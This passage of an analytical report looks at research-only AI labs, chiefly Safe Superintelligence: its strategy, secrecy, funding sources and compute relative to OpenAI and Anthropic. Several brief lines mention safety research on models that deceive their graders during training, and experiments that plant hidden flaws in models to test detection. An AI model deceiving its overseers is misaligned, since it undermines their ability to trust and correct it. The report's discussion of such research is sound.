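Much of the interview is about why a small lab might have a chance. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls the period from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research to follow. He thinks more data and computing power will still improve models but probably won't produce leaps like those of the past decade. In his view, the main obstacle is that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn a new skill from a few examples. If he's right, the next big advance will come from an idea, and a lab with 50 good researchers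 could find it before a company with thousands of employees.

Sutskever told Patel that there was still a lot to be said for staying out of day-to-day market competition, but he gave two reasons why SSI might change its plan for a straight shot to superintelligence. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, arguing that seeing a real system affects people more than reading essays about future AI. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed," he said, as quoted in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates*. He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

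This brings him closer to OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment than SSI's website suggests. If both would release their systems in stages, they disagree mainly about how capable the first release should be. OpenAI started with models that could do little harm. Under the original plan, SSI's first release would be close to superintelligence, so the public, governments and SSI would have much less time to learn from mistakes before they became serious.

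One of his two reasons, the value of letting people see powerful AI, is about safety, while the other, long timelines, is mostly about money and patience. According to FutureSearch (2026), Sutskever expects it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns like a person and goes on to surpass people. SSI's funds might last for five years, but $8 billion probably won't pay for 20 years of research with ten times the compute. So if SSI did release something, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had changed its mind about safety or needed income.

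The system he described makes early release more important. He imagines an AI that starts out like a very bright teenager and learns each job by doing it, rather than one that leaves the lab already knowing everything. Tests before release would show how it behaves at the start, but it might behave differently after a year of work in a hospital or a bank, and its developer could find this out only by watching it in use.

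Sutskever also described a goal for alignment, which SSI's website does not give. He tentatively suggested building AI that cares about sentient life in general, and thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that AIs could eventually far outnumber people, so an AI that valued all sentient beings might give humans little weight. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. SSI has published no experiments that test the idea.

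### The model that was due in August

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had gained access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, connected the two statements. Casado didn't name the model or its developer, and his firm invests in many other AI companies besides SSI.

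The rumours soon became more specific. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, though he called his information unverified. Globes reported that SSI seemed to have found a way to update a model's internal numbers while it reads a document. Some experts it cited thought this would make the model safer. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told the paper there was no proof of this and that constant learning might change the model's character "in an unexpected way".

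SSI did not launch anything in August. FutureSearch (2026) found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from SSI as of 14 November 2026, and no new post on its updates page since the Nvidia deal. SSI had never confirmed Baker's claim. He may have been wrong, or SSI may have postponed the release. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a delay was for safety reasons or because the model wasn't good enough.

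In August, FutureSearch estimated a 38 per cent chance that Safe Superintelligence would publicly release or announce anything by the end of 2026. It later cut that estimate to 8 per cent on one page and 5 per cent on another. It thinks the company will most likely stay completely silent until the end of 2028 (42 per cent), with a research paper or demonstration the next most likely outcome (30 per cent). These are one forecaster's guesses. One of the pages also wrongly dates the Patel interview to July 2026, which makes Sutskever's softer view look more recent than it is.

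Globes also reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It didn't say who made them, so this is little better than a rumour. If it's true, SSI's business model offers less protection than its founders promised. Investors can't easily take their money back, but they have influence because SSI may need more. Baker's announcement is a mild example of what investors can do without control, since it created public expectations of a launch that the company had not promised.

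### How SSI measures up on safety

Nobody outside SSI can currently say whether its models are as safe as commercial models of similar capability. SSI hasn't disclosed how capable its models are or named any outside evaluators. No member of the public has misused an SSI model, which is a real advantage of not releasing one. But any lab that releases nothing has the same advantage, however careless it is with the systems it runs internally.

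SSI's contribution to shared knowledge is easier to judge, because it has chosen not to publish any research. This is unusual even among neolabs, most of which have published some code. Labs without products can still publish. In June 2017, when OpenAI was 18 months old and sold nothing, its researchers and DeepMind's jointly published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour. Developers later used versions of that method to train the models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's early research helped the whole field partly because it was public.

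One reasonable argument for that policy is that SSI treats safety and capabilities as a single technical problem, so a paper on how it makes a model safe might also explain how to make one powerful. If its method is as good as Sutskever hopes, publishing it could help less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. But this argument applies only to SSI's central ideas and doesn't explain why it has published nothing. It could release a test for deceptive behaviour, for example, or a study of how existing open-weight models fail.

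No commercial developer is known to have changed its safety practice because of SSI, and other companies can't adopt methods they haven't seen. Sutskever may have influenced people through his interviews, and SSI may have encouraged investors to fund other labs without products, but neither is the safety research SSI was set up to do.

SSI may be doing excellent work, but its public record is consistent with either two years of progress on alignment or none. That is a problem for anyone using SSI as evidence for or against research-only labs, and a bigger one for anyone deciding whether to trust it with a very powerful system.

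SSI could let outsiders check more without revealing its secrets. It could publish a safety policy, as the leading commercial developers have done. Its website had none in 2025, and the Nvidia announcement doesn't mention one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires such a document only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a lab that sells nothing is exempt however much compute it uses. SSI could also state what share of its compute goes to safety research, or what result would make it stop a training run. And it could let a government institute or an independent evaluator test its models under a confidentiality agreement, since it has already shown its research to Nvidia.

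## Who pays for a lab that sells nothing?

Safe Superintelligence is one of dozens of AI labs that have no products and rely on outside funding. Most of this money comes from investors who hope a lab will build something very valuable. Charities and governments fund safety research, but they spend far less. A lab without products can therefore raise billions of dollars by promising powerful AI, but usually only millions to study whether AI is safe.

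### How much money neolabs have raised

Totals for the neolab boom differ widely because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. Leonis Capital, a venture capital firm, counts 119 labs, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of the firm's report. Radical Ventures, another investor, counts more than 40. Singh reports that The Economist counts 29 labs and $23 billion. *The Virgin Unicorns*, by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, lists 12, and Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that the investor VC Cafe counts ten.

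| Who counted | Labs | Money raised | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, in Singh | 29 | $23 billion | Labs founded over two years |
| Leonis Capital, in Sina Tech | 119 | $94.3 billion | Investment since 2024, including robotics, drug discovery and some companies with revenue |
| Radical Ventures | Over 40 | $40 billion | Researcher-led startups seeking long-term breakthroughs |
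| Etzioni | 12 | About $30 billion | Labs worth over $1 billion with no product on general sale |
| VC Cafe, in Ámbito | 10 | $11.6 billion | Each lab's latest large round only |

Leonis gets the highest total because it uses the broadest definition. Its list includes Mistral, which sells models and has annual recurring revenue of about $400 million, and the robotics company Skild, which has disclosed $30 million in revenue. Sixteen of the 119 companies disclose revenue. Some of the other 103 may also sell products, since private companies can keep their revenue private.

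Etzioni's 12 labs have raised more than The Economist's 29, probably because his total includes $16.2 billion for Project Prometheus, a lab co-founded by Jeff Bezos. If The Economist's $23 billion includes SSI's $8 billion, it can't also include Prometheus, because only $15 billion is left for the other 28 labs.

The totals also go out of date quickly. Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean runs, announced a $1.2 billion first round on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). That is about $28 million for each of the 43 people on its founding team. Radical Ventures was one of the two lead investors, so some of the people counting neolabs also own shares in them.

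These sums are all modest next to the finances of commercial developers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, more than SSI has ever raised. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News, so its costs were about $19 billion. At that rate, The Economist's $23 billion would cover less than four months of OpenAI's costs, and Leonis's $94.3 billion would cover about 15 months.

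This comparison exaggerates the gap in research money. OpenAI's loss includes share-based pay, which uses no cash, and the company has to run its models for a very large number of users. But as in 2025, its sales fell far short of its costs, and it lost $1.84 for every dollar of revenue.

### How long a billion dollars lasts

The time until a lab's money runs out is roughly its cash divided by its yearly costs. Suppose a research-only builder has raised $1 billion, employs 50 people at $1 million a year each and spends $150 million a year on compute. These are invented figures, but they fit Radical Ventures' estimate that compute usually makes up well over half of a neolab's spending. Ignoring interest, the sum is:

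$1,000 million ÷ ($50 million + $150 million) = 5 years

Few builders would keep their compute constant, though, because they eventually want to test their ideas on larger models. If the compute bill doubles every year, the lab spends $200 million in the first year and $350 million in the second, and runs out of money about eight months into the third.

A safety research organisation is much cheaper. If it employs 50 people at $300,000 each and spends $10 million a year on compute, its costs are $25 million a year, and $1 billion would last 40 years even without earning interest. At 4 per cent, the interest would be $40 million in the first year, more than enough to cover those costs. A single gift of that size could permanently end the organisation's need to raise funds, whereas a builder would soon need more.

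### Venture capital

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and make money when they sell them, usually after the startup is bought by a larger company or lists on a stock exchange. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) write in *The Neolab Wild West* that neolabs raise $50 million to $500 million before they have revenue, and that investors must be willing to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal. They work with NEA, a firm that invests in neolabs, and their article invites founders to get in touch, so they have a reason to sound patient. Venture funds normally have to return money to their backers after about ten years, which limits how long they can wait.

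Investors who take such risks want a very large return. Leonis gives the example of a lab valued at $32 billion, the same as SSI in 2025, that needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If the lab is eventually worth $100 billion, today's investors make only about 2.5 times their money, because the lab has to sell new shares and their portion shrinks. To make ten times their money, they need the lab to be worth nearly $400 billion. Investors in a lab valued at $1 billion that needs only $300 million more would make about 87 times their money if it reached the same $100 billion.

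Etzioni expects most of his 12 labs to return nothing. He calculates that a single winner would need to be worth about $1.3 trillion, ten times the labs' combined valuation, to make up for the others. Some investors agree that most will fail. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told the Wall Street Journal that the vast majority of neolabs would end up only slightly better than what already exists, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*.

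A lab with this kind of funding doesn't have to sell anything soon, but it has to aim for something huge. That suits a lab that wants to build superintelligence, but not one whose best possible result is a reliable way to tell whether other companies' models are deceiving people, however useful that would be.

#### Paying in stages

Drug companies also spend years on research before they have anything to sell, but Etzioni explains that their investors usually pay in stages, releasing money each time the company reaches a particular scientific result. Neolab investors hand over one large sum, mainly on the strength of the founders' CVs. Fewer than 10 per cent of drugs that have not yet entered human trials ever reach the market, so paying in stages lets biotech investors stop funding failures early. Etzioni cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies that went public between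 1997 and 2016, which found that together they created over $100 billion in net shareholder value even though more than half of them failed.

Paying in stages only works if everyone accepts the test at the end of each stage. A new drug has to pass several phases of human trials, and a regulator checks the results. Leonis points out that AI labs have no such sequence. Investors instead raise a neolab's valuation when it hires a famous researcher, secures a lot of compute or shows them internal test results that outsiders can't compare with other labs' results. They may even treat other investors' enthusiasm as evidence.

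Investors could in principle make part of their funding depend on safety, for example on an outside evaluation of the lab's models. They would first have to choose a measure, and existing safety benchmarks often give conflicting results or mostly measure capability. Paying in stages would also create deadlines, which would take away some of the freedom a lab gains by having no launch date.

#### When investors lose patience

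Radical Ventures thinks that when a neolab runs out of money, a larger company will usually take over its staff and technology. In a worse case, researchers leave for developers that offer ten times the pay, and nobody uses the work they leave behind. Some takeovers are generous. In May 2026 the software company SAP bought Prior Labs, which builds models for data in tables, and committed more than €1 billion to it, according to Joshi and colleagues.

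Etzioni cites Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion, as a warning. In 2024 Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology, leaving little of the company behind. Inflection is an imperfect example of a lab without a product, since it had released a chatbot called Pi in 2023, but it shows how quickly a lab's research can end up with a commercial developer. If a lab has promised not to sell anything until its AI is safe, a company that takes it over this way has no obligation to keep that promise.

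### Chip and cloud companies

Nvidia has invested in 34 of Leonis's 119 labs, more than any venture capital firm, and in nine of Etzioni's 12. Its reported $5 billion investment in SSI equals more than a fifth of The Economist's total for the whole boom. Microsoft made the same kind of investment in 2019, when it put its first $1 billion into OpenAI.

As with SSI, Nvidia can benefit from chip sales even if a lab's shares never become valuable, and cloud companies gain a customer for their data centres. This should make them more patient investors than a venture fund, at least while demand for AI is growing. But if demand fell, Nvidia's chip revenue and the value of its investments would fall together, and it might stop funding many labs at once.

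A lab also depends more on its chip supplier than on an ordinary shareholder, because the supplier is harder to replace. If a venture firm refuses to invest again, the lab can look for another.

### A parent company

Google supported DeepMind for nine years before directing it to work on Google's own products. Few outside investors would wait that long without knowing when they would get their money back, but they also couldn't simply redirect the lab's work as Google did.

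Researchers who dislike this arrangement can now find money elsewhere. Yann LeCun, who started Meta's research lab FAIR in 2013, left to found AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion. Dean's departure from Google is another example. Leonis argues that researchers set up neolabs when they believe in an idea so strongly that they are no longer satisfied with the compute their employer gives them. If that's right, venture capital has made long-term research less dependent on parent companies, but it has also given researchers a way to avoid a manager who refuses them compute for safety reasons.

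### Philanthropy

Donors don't expect a financial return, so they are well suited to funding research that nobody can sell. Leonis puts nine of the 119 labs it covers in a category that suits grants, because their ideas are fairly cheap to test but slow to make money. These nine labs work mainly on AI for science, probabilistic methods and safety. Together they have received 2 per cent of the capital, or about $1.9 billion, and only part of that is for safety.

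Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, enough to support the safety research organisation in the example above for about 19 months. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the same year, started with roughly $30 million. OpenAI's costs in the second quarter of 2026 were more than $8 million an hour, so $40 million would have covered less than five hours. Most of OpenAI's spending has nothing to do with safety research, but commercial developers don't publish a figure that would allow a fairer comparison.

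Donors often want influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. A safety organisation with one large donor can also lose its funding suddenly for reasons unrelated to its work. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had promised grants for AI safety and other causes before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and many researchers never received their money. The exchange's bankruptcy lawyers later investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

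The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could greatly increase philanthropic funding. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for work that helps society cope with the risks of AI. It gave no timetable and did not say how it would divide the money. Even 1 per cent of the pledge, $250 million, would be about six times the sum in Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. But most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so its ability to fund safety research depends on OpenAI's commercial success. Researchers who want a grant may also hesitate to publish findings that damage the company.

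### The state

Governments have funded neolabs partly by buying shares in them through state investment funds. Britain's Sovereign AI fund was one of several investors in Ineffable Intelligence, a lab founded by former DeepMind researcher David Silver that has raised $1.1 billion. Singapore's state-owned Temasek invested in AMI Labs.

Leonis thinks states are natural owners of labs whose ideas are expensive to test and slow to turn into products. It puts 60 of its 119 labs in this group, including the superintelligence labs without products, and these 60 hold about 60 per cent of the capital. Most of that money has come from private investors so far. Leonis compares these labs to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which governments funded because they wanted the capability. A government with that motive might accept waiting 20 years for revenue, but it would worry about another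 country getting there first. State funding can therefore replace commercial pressure with pressure from international competition.

Governments also give grants for safety research, but these are far smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, so about a fifth of a public fund for independent research comes from a company whose models the researchers may study.

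Public support changes with politics. The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and focused its work on crime and national security. A research-only lab that relied on such a body for funding might have to change its research when the government's priorities change.

### Does having no product remove commercial pressure?

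A lab without a product avoids pressure from customers and launch dates. Investors have kept funding Sutskever even though, according to Mint, he has promised them no breakthrough, product or revenue.

Investors still want to sell their shares for more than they paid, and most neolabs plan to have customers eventually. A lab without a product may just be at an early stage. Flapping Airplanes, which is trying to train models with less data, had 11 employees when it raised $180 million in January 2026. Later that year it raised another $1 billion, still without selling anything. Ámbito reports that the company intends to sell its technology once it works. Its co-founder Asher Spector has argued that even a 10 per cent improvement in what each chip can do would be worth a lot of money.

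Thinking Machines Lab shows how short the stage without a product can be. It raised $2 billion in 2025, at a $12 billion valuation, before releasing anything. One investor described a meeting with its founder, Mira Murati, as "the most absurd pitch meeting", because she couldn't answer questions about what she was building. In October 2025 the lab released Tinker, its tool for customising open-weight models, to a limited group of users, according to Fortune (2026). Leonis reports that the lab tried and failed to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion at the end of the year. Ámbito, citing VC Cafe, reports that the lab now also offers publicly available models and a way for other companies' software to use its technology.

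The Thinking Machines case suggests that investors' money and research-led founders don't prevent a quick move to products. It is weaker evidence that investors forced the move. The timing fits investor pressure, since a lab that wants to quadruple its valuation has a good reason to show that someone will use its work. But Murati had already said in July 2025 that a first product would come within months, and she never promised a lab without customers. The failed round also shows that releasing a product doesn't guarantee more money.

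Companies with products face pressure from shareholders too. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic was aiming to list on a stock exchange as early as November. OpenAI's Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety, and said he wanted to focus on the company's mission without the challenges of being newly public, according to Gulf News. He evidently thinks shareholders can distract even a developer with millions of customers from safety.

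Investor pressure on a research-only lab is likely to grow as its money runs down. A lab with five years of funding can ignore a competitor's launch, but one with six months left has to show something that will persuade someone to pay. If it has trained larger models each year, as labs usually do, its systems will also be more capable by then, and potentially more dangerous. The lab would therefore be least protected from commercial pressure when it most needed time to test its models.

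## Can a research-only lab get enough computing power?

In November 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever how it could tell its good ideas from its bad ones without the compute that other labs had. Sutskever replied that SSI was closer to its competitors than the budgets suggested, because commercial developers use much of their compute to run models for customers and put a lot of their research into product features. Once these are subtracted, he said, "the difference becomes a lot smaller".

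The main part of his argument is simple arithmetic:

research compute = total compute × (1 − share used for customers)

A developer that spends $10 billion on compute and uses 40 per cent of it for customers has $6 billion worth left for research. A research-only lab can use all of its compute for research. Sutskever must therefore be right that the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in budgets, but how much smaller depends on the share used for customers. A developer with 20 times as much compute as a small lab still has ten times as much for research if it uses half for customers. It would have to use 95 per cent for customers before the two had equal compute for research.

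### How much compute developers keep for research

The available figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic use between a quarter and a half of their compute for customers.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Customers | Share used for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft only) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 36% |
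| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At most 34% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, based the 2024 estimate on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. The assumption matters little, because a three-year period would lower the customers' share only from 26 to 23 per cent.

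Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports 2025 figures from leaked audited accounts, including OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Quartz (2026) reports the same payments and adds that OpenAI declined to comment. They exclude payments to other suppliers, which may explain why other estimates attribute more spending to serving customers. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs for the year at $8.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split between research and inference.

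Anthropic's figures for 2025 are Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. The 2026 figures are more reliable because they come from accounts Anthropic had to publish before listing on a stock exchange. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates research's share of compute from these accounts and an estimate of the cost of free access to Claude. Its research figure includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, so not all of it is research.

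On these figures, excluding the compute used to serve customers closes at most half of the gap. This effect has also weakened at Anthropic as the company has grown. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, yet the share of its compute used for customers, including free users, fell from at most 49 per cent to at most 34 per cent. Some of this fall may be temporary. Anthropic reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it would presumably have served more of them if it could.

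The formula also treats total compute as fixed, but customers help pay for it. After paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in that half-year, or nearly $11 billion. That was almost twice its bill for research compute. Without customers, Anthropic would have had a larger share of its compute for research but probably much less compute overall.

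OpenAI's accounts for 2025 fit Sutskever's view better. The company spent $7.5 billion on delivering its products and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, which together used up all its revenue, so investors in effect paid for all $19.18 billion of its research and development. They are still paying, since OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A lab with no customers could do the same research if investors gave it the same money, although OpenAI's investors presumably give so much partly because it has around a billion users.

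### What it would cost to match them

A research-only lab would have needed about $5 billion to match OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and $8 billion to $11 billion in 2025. If half of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend in 2026 again goes to research, matching it would take $25 billion that year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If two-thirds still went to research and internal work, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on those uses. At these rates, all the money SSI has raised would cover less than four months of research compute at either company.

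Patel raised a version of this objection in the interview, citing public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had in total. Sutskever replied that a large developer has many projects and several kinds of model, so its research compute "becomes fragmented". If OpenAI divided $10 billion equally among ten lines of research, a lab that spent $1 billion on one of them would have as much compute for it as OpenAI.

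This is the best part of Sutskever's case, but a developer with ten projects can move chips from nine of them to the tenth as soon as it looks promising. A small lab is already using all of its chips, so its advantage from concentrating them on one idea lasts only while competitors don't know about the idea or don't believe in it. That may be one reason for SSI's secrecy.

The gap also grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A lab that matched Anthropic's spending this year and kept it constant would spend a quarter as much as Anthropic next year. SSI plans to multiply its compute by ten with Nvidia's help. That would exceed Anthropic's growth rate for a year, but SSI would need similar deals to keep up after that.

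A small lab probably also pays more for each chip. Anthropic told investors that compute it buys at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Its contract with Google requires it to pay at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, whether or not it uses the chips. Few suppliers would accept a promise like that from a lab with no revenue, unless they also owned shares in it.

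The compute market may be turning in small labs' favour. In December 2026, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the frontier labs, so a small lab with cash has places to rent it.

### Which safety research needs the most compute

A research-only lab needs less computing power to match a developer's safety research than to match all of its research, because developers spend most of their research money on making models more capable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but Fortune reported the next year that it hadn't kept the promise. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of its research compute it uses for safety. If the share were 1 per cent in 2026, it would cost about $250 million,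 which a well-funded neolab could match.

How much compute a lab needs for safety research depends on whether it has to train a frontier model, run many experiments or study a model that already exists.

#### Training a frontier model

Some safety work has to happen while a developer trains one of its largest models. Researchers may want to filter dangerous material out of the training text and see what the finished model can still do, or watch for when a model starts to deceive its graders during training. They may also need to check whether a method that worked on smaller models still works on the largest.

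The cost of a training run is the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. It estimates that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The total is about $130 million using the low figures and $1.2 billion using the high ones.

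The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the period it studied cost around $500 million together, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute. The rest went to work such as experiments, basic research and generating training data with models. A lab at the frontier has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones.

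A lab that follows the leaders can skip many of those failures. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax, also Chinese, spent $142 million in the first nine months. Both have trained capable open-weight models. A research-only builder with $1 billion could afford similar spending for several years. But SSI can't save money by copying, because its whole case to investors is that it has a different technical approach.

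#### Running many experiments

Much alignment research consists of comparisons. Researchers might train a model to have a hidden flaw and test which of several methods finds it, or train five versions of the same model, each with a different way of grading its answers, and see which behaves best. More compute lets them make more comparisons and use bigger models.

Sutskever thinks new ideas need surprisingly little computing power. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom in 2012, needed two GPUs. He also noted that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. At $2 an hour each, 64 H100 GPUs cost about $1.1 million a year.

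Patel objected that the transformer became important only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and also accepted that much more compute helps a lab that wants to build the best system. So a few dozen chips may be enough to find an idea, but not to learn whether it still works in a model thousands of times larger. Testing at that scale matters a great deal for safety methods, as Anthropic argued in *Core Views*.

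A safety research organisation with a compute budget of $10 million a year could rent about 570 H100s around the clock. That would be enough for many experiments on models far below the frontier. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 3,000 times as many.

#### Studying an existing model

Red-teaming, tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to read a model's internal calculations all need a finished model, and running one costs far less than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of some large open-weight models, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each are enough. At $2 an hour per chip, the servers cost about $280,000 a year.

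An outside lab can also pay a commercial developer for access to its model, which runs on the developer's chips. This is often even cheaper, but the researchers then see only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Can open-weight models replace a lab's own?

Open-weight models let a lab study advanced AI without paying to train it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Even models small enough to run on a personal computer catch up with the frontier in less than a year, according to Epoch AI's review of its findings from 2025.

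Four months is a short delay for most safety research. A method for detecting deception that works on last summer's best models will probably still be useful in winter. Researchers can also do things with open weights that no developer would allow through a paid service, such as removing a model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them or changing its internal numbers one group at a time.

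The lag is longer than four months when measured against developers' unreleased models. Some of the most worrying behaviour might appear first during internal deployment. An outside lab that relies on open weights would learn about it only after another developer had published the weights of a similar model, by which time the original might have millions of users.

Two models with the same capability can also behave very differently, because their developers trained them on different data and graded them in different ways. Researchers who study an open-weight model may therefore learn little about how Claude or GPT behaves. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private too, which makes it hard to trace the cause of a bad habit.

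Research-only labs that rely on open-weight models need other companies to keep releasing them. Z.ai and MiniMax are commercial companies with shareholders, and they could decide to keep their next models closed. A lab that has never trained a large model itself would then have no new ones to study.

### Can public supercomputers fill the gap?

Governments have built computers that researchers can use without paying commercial prices, but they are all much smaller than the ones the leading developers use. The table compares three public machines with Epoch AI's middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It counts each chip in the public machines as one H100, which is roughly right.

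| Who or what | Compute, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,750 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | About 5,450 |

Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI's true figure could be between 1.25 million and 2.19 million. Even at the bottom of that range, OpenAI had about 230 times as much compute as Isambard-AI, which was Britain's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in 2025. Based on Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5, the whole of Isambard-AI would have needed between 22 months and eight years to train it. JUPITER, the largest of the three public machines, would have needed between five months and nearly two years.

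No lab gets a whole public supercomputer for that long. Climate, materials and disease researchers want time on the same machines, and usually have to apply for a fixed amount of it. Public programmes also tend to favour research that will be published, which suits a nonprofit that designs safety tests but would be awkward for a lab as secretive as SSI.

The US National AI Research Resource is a programme that offers researchers time on government computers, along with chips, cloud credits and model access donated by companies. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute every 19 days in 2026.

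The European Union announced a larger plan in 2025 for up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, one site would have about a seventeenth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Newer chips would make the site several times more powerful, but OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, so a site that takes two years to build could be further behind OpenAI when it opens than when it was planned.

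Public supercomputers can still support useful safety research. Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. Apertus is well behind the leading models, but safety researchers can trace its behaviour back to its training data, which they can't do with most commercial models. A few hundred chips on Isambard-AI for several months would be a large grant for a university group running alignment experiments.

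### Will AI agents widen the gap?

Developers have begun using AI agents for research, including safety research. If agents can do the work of many good researchers, a lab's output may depend less on how many people it employs and more on how many agents and experiments it can run. This would favour the labs with the most compute.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, projects that the leading company will use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers, but 35 per cent for their experiments and 20 per cent to generate training data. The forecasters expect very fast progress, and the exact shares may be wrong. But it is plausible that experiments will need more compute than running the AI researchers, because an agent can take minutes to propose an experiment that occupies hundreds of chips for a week.

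A safety research organisation with 570 chips and ten researchers has 57 chips per researcher. If it adds 90 agents that also run experiments, there are fewer than six chips for each researcher or agent. The organisation will have many more ideas and can choose the best of them, but it can't test any more than before. A developer with a million chips can give many more new agents enough chips to run experiments.

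Outside labs also pay more to use models. In the first half of 2026, it cost Anthropic about 15 cents to provide each dollar's worth of service to its customers. Its own researchers can therefore use Claude for a small fraction of what an outside lab pays, on average and excluding the cost of creating the model. The advantage is smaller when Anthropic is short of compute, because using Claude internally then means giving up a sale. But Anthropic's staff may also have models that outsiders can't buy.

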